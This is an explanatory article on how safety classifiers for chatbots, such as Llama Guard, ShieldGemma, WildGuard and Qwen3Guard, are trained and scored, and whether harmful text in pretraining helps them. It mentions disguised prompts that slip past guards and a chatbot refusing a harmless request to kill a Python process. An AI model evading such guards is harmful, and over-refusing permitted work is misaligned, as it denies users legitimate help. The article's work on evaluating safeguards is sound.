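# Safety classifiers fine-tuned from general-purpose language models, and what they owe to harmful text in pretraining

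## What a safety classifier built from a language model does

A safety classifier is a program that reads text and decides whether it breaks a set of rules about harmful content. Companies that run chatbots use one to check users' messages or the chatbot's replies, and they can block whatever it flags. Most current classifiers of this kind are themselves large language models, like the chatbots. *Opir* (2026) describes their shared template, in which developers take a general-purpose language model, train it further to give a verdict in a fixed format, and usually include the rules in its input. The resulting model, called a guard model, classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) stresses that the guard model's check is separate, so an operator does not depend only on the chatbot's own training to make it behave well.

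Meta pioneered the approach with Llama Guard in December 2023. In 2024, Google followed with ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI with WildGuard. Newer families have since appeared, but Llama Guard is still in use. *UniGuard*, published in October 2026, uses Llama Guard 3 and the Qwen3Guard models as the widely used guards to test its own against.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and chat models

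A language model takes a stretch of text and estimates which token, meaning a word or a piece of one, comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, which developers set in stages, starting with pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining Meta's model of that name on 2 trillion tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage gives a model "a broad base of information and contextual understanding". That base includes any insults, threats and dangerous instructions in the web text, unless the developers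 remove them first.

Fine-tuning continues the training of the same weights on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. A developer might show the model medical reports, conversations, or messages labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says fine-tuning helps because it lets models "utilise existing knowledge and capabilities" for the task.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. If a user asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well write a similar request about climate change, as if continuing a list of homework questions (Fortune, 2022). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the company's remedy, InstructGPT, a set of models trained with human feedback to follow instructions. A chat model is a pretrained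 model that has had this sort of further training. Meta released both a pretrained model, Llama 2, and a version fine-tuned for dialogue, Llama 2-Chat.

Developers can fine-tune a guard from a general-purpose model that has only been pretrained or from one that has also been trained to follow instructions. Llama Guard starts from the pretrained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, while ShieldGemma starts from instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2. Chat training often teaches a model something about harm too. For Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues had annotators write prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, together with the safe answers the model should give instead. A guard built on a chat model may therefore draw on this kind of training as well as on the web text used in pretraining, which makes it harder to trace where the guard learned about harm.

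### Judging the prompt and judging the response

A guard can judge what the user typed (prompt classification) or what the chatbot wrote back (response classification). *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference with an exchange in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant says to go to the zoo and steal one. The question is safe, since a person may ask it out of curiosity or to learn the law, but the guard should label the answer unsafe and file it under criminal planning. A classifier that gave the whole exchange a single label would have to either flag the safe question or let the unsafe answer through.

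An unsafe prompt can also get a safe response, as when someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the chatbot declines. WildGuard adds a third task for such cases, which is to detect whether the chatbot refused.

The rules also differ between the two jobs. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) forbids user input that contains harmful content or seeks to obtain it, so even a politely worded request can break the rule. The rule for output covers only what the chatbot generates, but the guard reads the user's message as context. It often needs that context, because "yes, that amount is enough" can be harmless after a question about flour and dangerous after one about sleeping pills. Llama Guard's policy has a self-harm rule that makes sense only for responses. When a person expresses an intent to hurt themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources counts as inappropriate, even if it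 is entirely supportive.

### Policies and harm categories

A guard applies a policy, which is a written list of harm categories with definitions. Llama Guard's first policy had six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. No standard list exists. ShieldGemma's policy also has six categories, but it includes harassment and profanity and has no separate category for drugs. *Bielik Guard* (2026) notes that Llama Guard 3 adopted 14 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and that Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe.

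These lists include both toxic text and hazardous knowledge. Toxic text, such as slurs and threats, is openly abusive. Hazardous knowledge may read like a textbook, and it includes instructions for making explosives or chemical weapons, which fall under guns and illegal weapons in Llama Guard's policy. A guard has to recognise both kinds, and what helps it recognise one may not help with the other.

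Definitions also have exceptions. ShieldGemma's policy permits anatomical terms and sex education. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's own moderation system, exempts hate speech that a writer quotes in order to comment on it. One example, "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail", is labeled "not hateful" although it contains nearly every word of a death threat. A list of banned words would get it wrong. The classifier has to work out how the sentence uses the words, which is a large part of the appeal of building one from a model already trained on a great deal of text.

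### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Harmful messages are rare in ordinary use. When Markov and colleagues drew random samples from OpenAI's traffic, only 3.4% earned any undesired label. Plain accuracy, the share of messages that a classifier gets right, is then a poor guide. Suppose that a guard reads 1,000 messages of which 34 are unsafe, in line with that rate, and that it produces these invented results:

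| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe message | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Safe message | 16 | 950 | 966 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The guard is right 974 times, an accuracy of 97.4%. But a program that passed everything would score 96.6% and catch nothing.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe: 24 / 40 = 0.60. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard flags: 24 / 34 ≈ 0.71. Low precision annoys users with false alarms, and low recall lets harm through. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

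F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.65

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a guard cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

All of these numbers depend on a threshold. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability the model gives to that word yields a score. The operator must choose the threshold on that score at which a message is flagged. If the operator of the imaginary guard lowers the threshold until it flags 80 messages, it might catch 30 of the 34 unsafe messages, which would raise recall to 0.88 and lower precision to 0.38. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve is the AUPRC. It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the guard ranks unsafe messages above safe ones, regardless of which threshold the operator later chooses.

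F1 and AUPRC can differ widely for the same tool. In ShieldGemma's comparison, OpenAI's moderation service has an AUPRC of 0.588 but an F1 of only 0.254 on ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts. An AUPRC that high should allow a much better F1 at some threshold, so the low F1 probably reflects a threshold that didn't suit the data. WildGuard returns labels without scores, so comparisons with it have to use F1.

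The share of unsafe messages in the test set matters even more. A guard that guesses at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to that share, about 0.03 in the traffic above. In the data that Meta collected for Llama Guard, about 48% of the prompts were unsafe. If half the messages were unsafe, the imaginary guard's precision would rise from 0.60 to about 0.98, with the same rates of catches and false alarms. Published scores can thus rank guards on one test set, but they are a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator would see, and scores from different test sets aren't comparable.

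### The tools that came before

Automatic moderation predates chatbots. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 to help publishers with their comment sections. Other programs send it a short text over the internet, and it returns a score for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the tool. They report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they fault it for scoring each text in isolation, without regard to who is speaking to whom. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Researchers nevertheless used it widely, in some cases to remove toxic documents from the training data of language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives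 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day.

Perspective's later versions already combined pretraining with fine-tuning. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of about 102 million parameters. Jigsaw and Google pretrained it on equal parts general web text and a private collection of some 4.6 billion comments and messages, the kind of writing in which abuse turns up. They then fine-tuned it on 38 million labelled records.

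OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which Markov and colleagues describe, came closer to a guard model. OpenAI took a small GPT model pretrained on a large body of text and replaced its last layer with eight outputs, one for each category of undesired content. OpenAI has since moved the service to a model that also reads images. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) evaluates that newer model. In the 2022 comparison, each company's tool scored higher on that company's own data. Perspective reached an AUPRC of 0.977 on Jigsaw's toxic comments, compared with 0.930 for OpenAI's model. On hateful content in OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's model reached 0.797 and Perspective 0.691. Such scores depend largely on whether the policy behind a tool matches the policy behind the labels.

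Inan and colleagues saw four shortcomings in tools of this generation when developers used them to guard a chatbot:

- They did not separate the risk posed by the user from the risk posed by the assistant.
- Each enforced a fixed policy, which its customers could not change.
- Customers could reach them only through an API, and so could not fine-tune them for their own purposes.
- The models underneath were small, which limited what they could do.

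Meta built Llama Guard to address all four. It has separate instructions for prompts and responses, it reads the policy as part of its input, anyone can download its weights, and at 7 billion parameters it is almost seventy times the size of the Perspective model. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from 0.837 with its own categories to 0.847 when the researchers put OpenAI's categories into its input, and to 0.872 when they added descriptions and a few examples. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856.

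The wider comparison needs some care. These are the AUPRC figures that Meta reported, with the target policy in Llama Guard's input but no examples:

| | Meta's prompts | Meta's responses | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's wide margins are all on Meta's own data, which was labelled under the same policy Meta had used to train it. On prompts about guns and illegal weapons, it scored 0.798 against 0.035 and 0.054 for the two older tools, but neither of those tools had a category for such prompts. ToxicChat is a fairer test because none of the three was trained on it, and there Llama Guard's lead over OpenAI's service shrinks to about 0.04. The table also doesn't show which of the four changes produced the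 lead, and only the last of them, the larger model, relates to what a classifier learned in pretraining.

There is still good reason to suspect that pretraining contributes a lot. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard on only about 10,500 labelled examples, whereas Jigsaw used 38 million for Perspective, in many languages and including some translations. So few examples can hardly have taught a model what a slur is, or which chemicals go into a bomb. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard's knowledge is limited by its training data, especially its pretraining data. Touvron and colleagues had left toxic text in that data partly to make Llama 2 more useful for classifying hate speech. Their toxicity classifier marked only about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic, but if those documents were of average length, they would still contain about 4 billion of the 2 trillion tokens.

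How much of a guard's accuracy comes from its base model's pretraining rather than from fine-tuning? Does that part depend on harmful text in the pretraining data, or would the rest of the web text have been enough?

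## How Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard are trained

Turning a general-purpose model into a guard takes very little training compared with pretraining. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard for 500 steps on a single machine with eight GPUs, which was about one pass through its examples. Google fine-tuned ShieldGemma, and the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned WildGuard, also on labelled prompts and responses. The training methods differ mainly in who wrote and labelled the examples, and in which shortcuts the developers tried to stop the model from learning.

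### Llama Guard

To build Llama Guard's training data, Inan and colleagues at Meta took the first human message from each conversation in a public Anthropic dataset about chatbot harmlessness. They used an internal version of Llama to write new responses, some complying with the request and others refusing it. Meta's red team, whose usual job is to provoke bad behaviour in models, labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and recorded any category it violated. After discarding badly formatted items, the researchers had 13,997 prompt-response pairs. They used a random three quarters of these, about 10,500, for fine-tuning and kept the rest as a test set.

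The categories vary widely in size. Of the 13,997 prompts, 7,228 are safe, 3,915 fall under criminal planning and 1,750 under violence and hate. Only 166 concern guns and illegal weapons, and 89 concern self-harm. After the split, the training set had about 125 prompts about weapons and fewer than 70 about self-harm.

Each Llama Guard training example is a block of text containing an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the policy's numbered categories with their descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The correct output is either "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a new line by the codes of the violated categories, such as O3. In Llama 2's vocabulary, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the score comes from the first output token. An operator can get a score for one category by including only that category in the input and using the same token.

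There is an obvious shortcut in this set-up. If the same six categories stood before every conversation, a request for help with building a gun would always be unsafe, and the model could learn to judge the conversation without using the policy at all. Meta therefore altered the examples during training. Suppose that a user asks how to build an untraceable gun and that weapons are category 3:

| Change to the example | Categories in the input | Correct output |
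|---|---|---|
| None | All six, with weapons as number 3 | unsafe, O3 |
| Drop categories that the text does not violate | Violence and hate, sexual content, weapons | unsafe, O3 |
| Drop the category that the text violates | The other five | safe |
| Shuffle the numbers | All six, with weapons as number 5 | unsafe, O5 |

Dropping categories that the text doesn't violate teaches the model that irrelevant rules shouldn't affect the verdict. Dropping the violated category teaches it to label a dangerous request safe if the policy has no rule against it, so the label depends on both the text and the policy. Shuffling the category numbers prevents the model from memorising that O3 means weapons, so it has to use the description beside the number.

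This training is meant to let an operator switch to a new policy without further fine-tuning. Switching to OpenAI's category names raised Llama Guard's AUPRC on OpenAI's test set by only 0.01. Either the two policies overlap so much that the switch makes little difference, or Llama Guard still relies on what it learned from Meta's policy.

### ShieldGemma

Google had language models write most of the data for ShieldGemma, using Gemini unless it specified another model. Gemini first listed harmful topics and ordinary uses for a chatbot, such as writing emails, tweets and FAQs. A model then combined these into prompts, and another wrote harmful or benign responses as instructed. In one prompt shown in *ShieldGemma*, someone hiring a head chef for a restaurant asks for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. The prompt was meant to be an example of hate speech, but it is far from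 clear that it breaks the rule, so Google left the final labels to human raters.

This process yielded 50,000 prompts and 50,000 prompt-response pairs. Google then gave batches of them to a critic model, which suggested how to make the data more varied or more difficult, and a second model used those suggestions to write 20,000 more examples. Adding 14,000 items from Anthropic's human-written data brought the total to 134,000.

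Paying people to label all of it would have been expensive, so Google selected 15,000 examples with a method called cluster-margin sampling:

1. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, turned each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts had similar lists. A clustering algorithm grouped them.
2. Gemma 1, the predecessor of the model that Google would fine-tune, estimated the probability that each text violated the policy.
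3. Google computed each text's margin, the distance of that probability from 0.5. A text at 0.97 has a margin of 0.47, and one at 0.55 has a margin of 0.05.
4. It kept the texts with the smallest margins, plus 10% of the high-margin ones in case Gemma was confidently wrong, and then drew from the clusters in turn so that no single topic dominated.

Google could use Gemma 1 to select fine-tuning data only because the general-purpose model already had some ability to recognize what violates a safety policy. The selection removed most of the examples that Gemma 1 could classify with confidence and kept mainly those it was uncertain about. A small dataset of such cases can refine the boundary a model draws between violating and acceptable text, but it relies on the model having learned roughly where that boundary is before fine-tuning.

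Three raters judged each selected example, and the majority decided the label. Google set aside 4,500 examples for testing and trained on 10,500, a number chosen to match Llama Guard. To keep the guard from treating the mention of a group as a sign of harm, Google also added copies of training examples in which a model had replaced one identity term, such as a nationality, with another and left the label unchanged. People then checked the copies and removed bad ones. *ShieldGemma* warns that a swap can still change the guard's verdict, and attributes this largely to biases in the pretraining data.

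Google fine-tuned instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters for 4,000 steps. Each input contains the rule for one harm type, and the model must answer whether the text breaks it, with "Yes" or "No" as its first token. A formula turns the probabilities of those two tokens into a score:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. T is a temperature and α an allowance for uncertainty, and the operator sets both. When T is 1, exp(LL(Yes)) is simply the probability of "Yes". Suppose that the model gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", with the remaining 0.2 spread over other tokens:

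- With α = 0, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
- With α = 0.1, it is (0.6 + 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.70.

A positive α moves the score towards 0.5, and the effect is stronger when the model gives both answers low probability. If "Yes" had 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the score with α = 0 would still be 0.75, but with α = 0.1 it would fall to 0.57. Raising T also moves scores towards 0.5. In the original example with α = 0, a T of 2 gives 0.63. Raising T this way changes which messages cross a fixed threshold but not their order, so it doesn't affect AUPRC. Google used α = 0 and T = 1 for its published results and took the highest score across the harm types as the overall score.

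The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma reached an AUPRC of 0.907 on OpenAI's test set and 0.782 on ToxicChat. Its average was 0.108 higher than Llama Guard's, and both models were trained on the same number of examples. The comparison doesn't show whether the synthetic data or the newer base model caused the improvement. ShieldGemma's average F1 on those two sets was also about 0.04 higher than WildGuard's, but Google reported ShieldGemma's F1 at the best possible threshold, and WildGuard doesn't offer a choice of threshold.

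The 2-billion-parameter version scored 0.887 and 0.778, only slightly below the larger versions. If larger base models know more about harm, that knowledge did little to raise these scores. However, all three versions had gone through both pretraining and chat training, so the result doesn't show that a guard would work without either.

### WildGuard

*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) aimed to fix two weaknesses of the open guards that existed at the time. They often missed harmful requests that a user had disguised, and they could not reliably tell whether a chatbot had refused. Refusals need their own label because a harmless response can be either an answer or a refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), the chatbot may explain the command or may refuse to assist with violence. Both responses are safe, but only the explanation is useful, and a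 developer checking whether a chatbot is overcautious needs to know which it gave.

WildGuard is fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.3, a pretrained model from Mistral. WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with responses. They cover 13 kinds of risk, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. About 87% of the items are synthetic. Another 11% are prompts that annotators wrote for earlier safety datasets, including Anthropic's, and the remaining 2%, or 1,888 prompts, come from real conversations between users and chatbots.

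The researchers used GPT-4 to write harmless prompts that look dangerous, like the one about Python, and others that discuss a sensitive topic for a legitimate reason. Without these prompts, a model could get most of its training examples right by treating words such as "kill" as evidence of harm. The dataset also contains nearly equal numbers of disguised prompts with harmful and harmless aims (15,778 and 15,750), so the disguise alone doesn't help a model predict the correct label.

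Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to several chat models with an instruction either to comply or to refuse. GPT-4 wrote additional responses of the kind that an early version of the guard had misclassified, mostly answers that comply but add warnings. It also labelled the other models' responses for all three tasks, and the researchers recategorised those that had not turned out as intended. Human annotators then labelled a sample of 500 items. GPT-4's labels matched the majority human label on 92% of items for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for response harm.

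The 82% means that nearly one response label in five differed from human judgement. People also disagreed with each other. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.50 on response harm and 0.72 on refusals. Some of the errors guards make on responses must therefore reflect labels that another group of annotators would have set differently.

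WildGuard learns all three tasks together, producing a verdict on each from the same input. These are the F1 scores that Rao and colleagues reported in 2024, as percentages:

| | Prompt harm, public tests | Response harm, public tests | Refusal, WildGuard's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 74.4 | 62.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 77.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 92.4 |
| WildGuard | 86.1 | 82.4 | 88.6 |

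An open model with 7 billion parameters matched GPT-4 at judging harm but still trailed it at recognising refusals. The refusal column is unfair to the Llama Guard models because they have no label for refusals, so the researchers counted a response as a refusal whenever those models classified it as safe.

Rao and colleagues also retrained the guard several times, leaving out one source of data each time. The losses were largest where a test resembled the missing source:

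| Source left out | Test | F1 with it | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic disguised prompts | Disguised prompts in WildGuard's test | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| Synthetic direct prompts | HarmBench prompts | 98.9 | 79.3 |
| Prompts from real users | ToxicChat | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Prompts by annotators | Public response tests, average | 82.4 | 76.4 |

Real users' prompts are only about 2% of the data, but the pretrained model and tens of thousands of synthetic examples did not compensate for their absence on ToxicChat, which consists of real prompts. However, removing the synthetic direct prompts slightly raised F1 on all the prompts in WildGuard's test set, from 88.9 to 89.8. Training a separate model for each task lowered the average score on public response tests to 76.4, so learning about prompts and refusals seems to have helped the guard judge responses.

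Rao and colleagues also fine-tuned six base models, including Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo, on the same data. All six scored between 85.9 and 87.0 on the public prompt tests. Their scores on responses varied somewhat more, from 78.8 to 82.4. The researchers concluded that the training data mattered more than the choice of base model.

The result for Llama 2 is especially useful because Llama Guard is built on the same model. After training on WildGuard's data, Llama 2 scored 86.0 on the prompt tests, almost 12 points above Llama Guard. Much of the gain came on HarmBench, where F1 rose from 67.2 to 94.7, but on OpenAI's test set it fell from 75.8 to 72.8. Fine-tuning data can evidently make a large difference to a guard whose pretraining stays the same, partly by bringing its criteria for harm closer to those of the people who labelled the tests. But the experiment compares six finished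 base models without sorting them by what their developers had removed from the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of harmful text in pretraining.

### The guards of 2025 and 2026

Newer guards mostly keep the basic design, but their developers use far more data. *TRACE* (2026) lists 514,617 training samples for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards, 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 1.91 million for PolyGuard, compared with 13,997 labelled examples for the first Llama Guard. Meta fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 in 2025, and *TRACE* lists its training data only as in-house, without a count.

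The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training at the new scale in detail. Alibaba started from instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each category in its policy, it collected a few seed prompts and had language models write more, sometimes ones that had to include a given keyword. Many prompts came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model would not learn to associate the word "make" with harm. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and their combined votes reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels on a validation set. Alibaba also machine-translated examples into 15 more languages.

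Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", in addition to "safe" and "unsafe". To assign it, Alibaba split the data in half and trained two guards on the first half, changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples so that one guard became strict and the other permissive. Both guards then labelled the second half, and Alibaba marked an example as controversial if the two labels differed. It repeated the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct errors in the labels. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

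Alibaba tested its guards and several others on seven English sets of prompts and seven of responses. The table gives average F1 in percent. The two strict-mode rows are averages of the scores that Alibaba published for each test:

| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 70.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | 82.9 | 78.1 |
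| WildGuard (7B) | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B), strict mode | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), better mode for each test | 90.0 | 83.9 |

Alibaba's headline prompt score, the 90.0 in the last row, uses whichever mode does better on each test. An operator who kept to one mode would get about 86, slightly below PolyGuard and about the same as WildGuard, which is more than a year older. On responses, Qwen3Guard leads in either mode. Llama Guard 4 scores below Llama Guard 3 on both tasks, so a later release is not necessarily better at English text. ShieldGemma's scores may be low partly because its policy covers fewer kinds of harm than some of these test sets do.

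The advance is clearer in languages other than English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, WildGuard's F1 is 93.9 in English but averages only 43.9 across all the languages, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 85.0. Qwen3Guard does nearly as well on 30 languages that made up little or none of its fine-tuning data, scoring 83.9 in strict mode, which Alibaba credits to the multilingual training of the Qwen3 base models. Differences between model sizes support this explanation. On English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter guard is only 1.5 points ahead of the 0.6-billion one in strict mode, but on those 30 languages it is almost 12 points ahead. The base model's knowledge seems to matter most where fine-tuning data is scarce. However, this is knowledge of languages in general, and the results don't show how much of it came from harmful text.

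*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently ranks 33 systems from 17 developers. Its content moderation prompts include 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first in strict mode, catching 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagging none of the harmless ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 93.1% and PolyGuard 92.9%. Qwen3Guard also caught 95.8% of harmful responses, again without false alarms.

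That perfect record on harmless text would probably not hold in practice, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. Alibaba's own tests include some, and strict mode can be too strict in those tests. On OpenAI's test set, which has a more permissive policy, strict mode has an F1 of 68.8, compared with 81.3 for loose mode.

General-purpose chat models did about as well as the best guards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Waibl and colleagues instructed to act as a moderator, caught 93.5% of harmful prompts with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Its result did not differ significantly from that of Qwen3Guard, whose main advantage was speed, at 0.19 seconds per prompt compared with 0.72. For this kind of clear-cut harm, fine-tuning a guard seems to put knowledge that chat models already have into a smaller, faster model. Those chat models had been through both pretraining and safety training,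 and the knowledge could have come from either.

Some developers now train guards to reason before or after giving a verdict, and to apply rules that the operator writes. According to *TRACE*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), built on the company's 20-billion-parameter open model, can do both. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard of this kind, which NVIDIA made by fine-tuning a Gemma 3 model on reasoning generated by Qwen3-32B. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard still gives its verdict in the first token, as Llama Guard did, and adds an explanation only on request. *UniGuard*'s comparison guards include PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, which check for violations of a given policy, and AgentDoG, which examines the record of an AI agent's actions instead of a single exchange.

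*PGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, describes a small detector trained on the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. This approach needs no separate language model and leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. The detector weighs the layers differently for each token and produces a risk score as the chatbot generates its response. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it adds at most 2.3% overhead. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, PGuard reached an average F1 of 0.836 on text prompts, close to Qwen3Guard by Alibaba's account. A small detector probably couldn't do this unless the chatbot's activations already distinguished harmful text from harmless text fairly well.

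### Harmful examples written by language models

As the datasets grew, developers relied more on language models to write the harmful text in them. *ShieldGemma* justifies this by noting that such models have "absorbed vast knowledge during pretraining". But safety training teaches chat models not to write the text that guard developers need. Alibaba found that its chat models rarely produced unsafe responses, so it used Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which had only been pretrained. Rao and colleagues included several Dolphin models, which are chat models fine-tuned to comply with requests that others refuse.

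A guard can therefore benefit from harmful text that was not in its own base model's pretraining data. If a developer filtered that data but fine-tuned the model on examples written by an unfiltered model, the examples would bring back some of what the filter had removed. Somebody would still need to have an unfiltered model. How much a guard could learn this way is also uncertain, because none of these developers fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered versions of one base model on the same data and compared the results.

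The examples need not be factually correct to be useful. Waibl and colleagues used an uncensored Mistral model to write harmful responses for their tests, and did not check whether details such as lethal doses were accurate. In their view, a guard has to recognise harmful intent and the type of content, but does not have to check the facts. If they are right, a developer could produce convincing examples of dangerous instructions without a model that can write accurate ones.

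Synthetic text can also carry the style of the model that wrote it. In an early run of the same benchmark, a Mistral model with only 3 billion parameters was far ahead of every other system, catching about 97% of the harmful text. Waibl and colleagues suspected that it was picking up the style of the related model that had written many of the examples. When a model from outside the comparison paraphrased the 380 synthetic harmful prompts, the Mistral model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A guard trained mostly on synthetic examples might likewise learn to recognise the generating model's style as well as the harm, and then do worse on text from real people.

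## What a guard must know about harm, and the argument against filtering its base model

Anyone who fine-tunes a guard on a few thousand examples is relying on a base model that already knows something about harm. That phrase can mean at least four things:

- The model has read toxic text, such as insults and threats.
- It has read about harm in neutral text, such as a news report of an attack, a court judgment or a medical page on overdoses.
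- It holds hazardous knowledge, such as the steps that turn a legal chemical into a poison.
- It can recognise harm, so that it labels a threat or a dangerous request correctly.

The operator of a guard cares only about whether it recognises harmful text, so the case against filtering its base model depends on how much that ability comes from reading such text in pretraining. It also depends on whether a model can recognise harmful text without being able to write it, since developers filter pretraining data largely to stop chatbots from producing such text. If the two abilities always came together, any filter that made a chatbot safer would also make a guard worse at recognising harmful text.

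### Topical and toxic web pages

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, divide web pages about harm into two classes, topical and toxic, and count all other pages as safe. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, like an encyclopaedia article on riots or clinical guidelines for eating disorders. A toxic page promotes the harm or helps someone commit it, like a post that endorses terrorism or a guide to buying drugs on the dark web.

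The researchers, who work at Microsoft, wrote a prompt that makes OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni sort pages in this way, and ran it on a million pages from each of three collections. Common Crawl is a largely unfiltered copy of the web. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned collections that developers use for pretraining. The table gives the share of pages in each class:

| | Toxic, all kinds | Toxic, hate and violence | Toxic, sexual | Topical, all kinds |
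|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

C4 has more than three topical pages for every toxic one, so deleting all the toxic pages would still leave plenty of text about harm. The two cleaned collections contain much less pornography than Common Crawl, but their share of pages that promote hate or violence is no lower, so the pretraining data of a model trained on either collection includes some of those pages.

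GPT-4 Omni missed 21% of the toxic pages in a set of 491 that two experts had labelled, and its F1 was 0.83. "Toxic" here covers more than abusive language. A politely written guide to financial fraud counts because it helps people commit a crime. A virology paper promotes no harm and so doesn't count, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on such papers might make a model more useful for dangerous biology. Filtering out toxic pages would therefore remove some hazardous knowledge, mainly criminal how-to guides, but leave much of the scientific kind.

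### Recognising harm without writing it

Mendu and colleagues also trained a classifier, HarmFormer, to recognise harmful pages. They fine-tuned it from Longformer, a model with 149 million parameters that reads long documents but was not built to generate text, so HarmFormer cannot write harmful pages itself. It labels each page safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. On OpenAI's moderation test set, HarmFormer had an F1 of 0.73, while Llama Guard 3 had 0.66 to 0.70, depending on how much of OpenAI's policy the researchers included in its input.

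So a classifier can recognise harm about as well as a well-known guard without being able to write harmful text. But HarmFormer needed about 253,000 labelled pages for fine-tuning, about 24 times as many examples as the first Llama Guard. Its base model was also pretrained on ordinary text, which may well have included some abuse, so its success doesn't show that a model could do without harmful text altogether.

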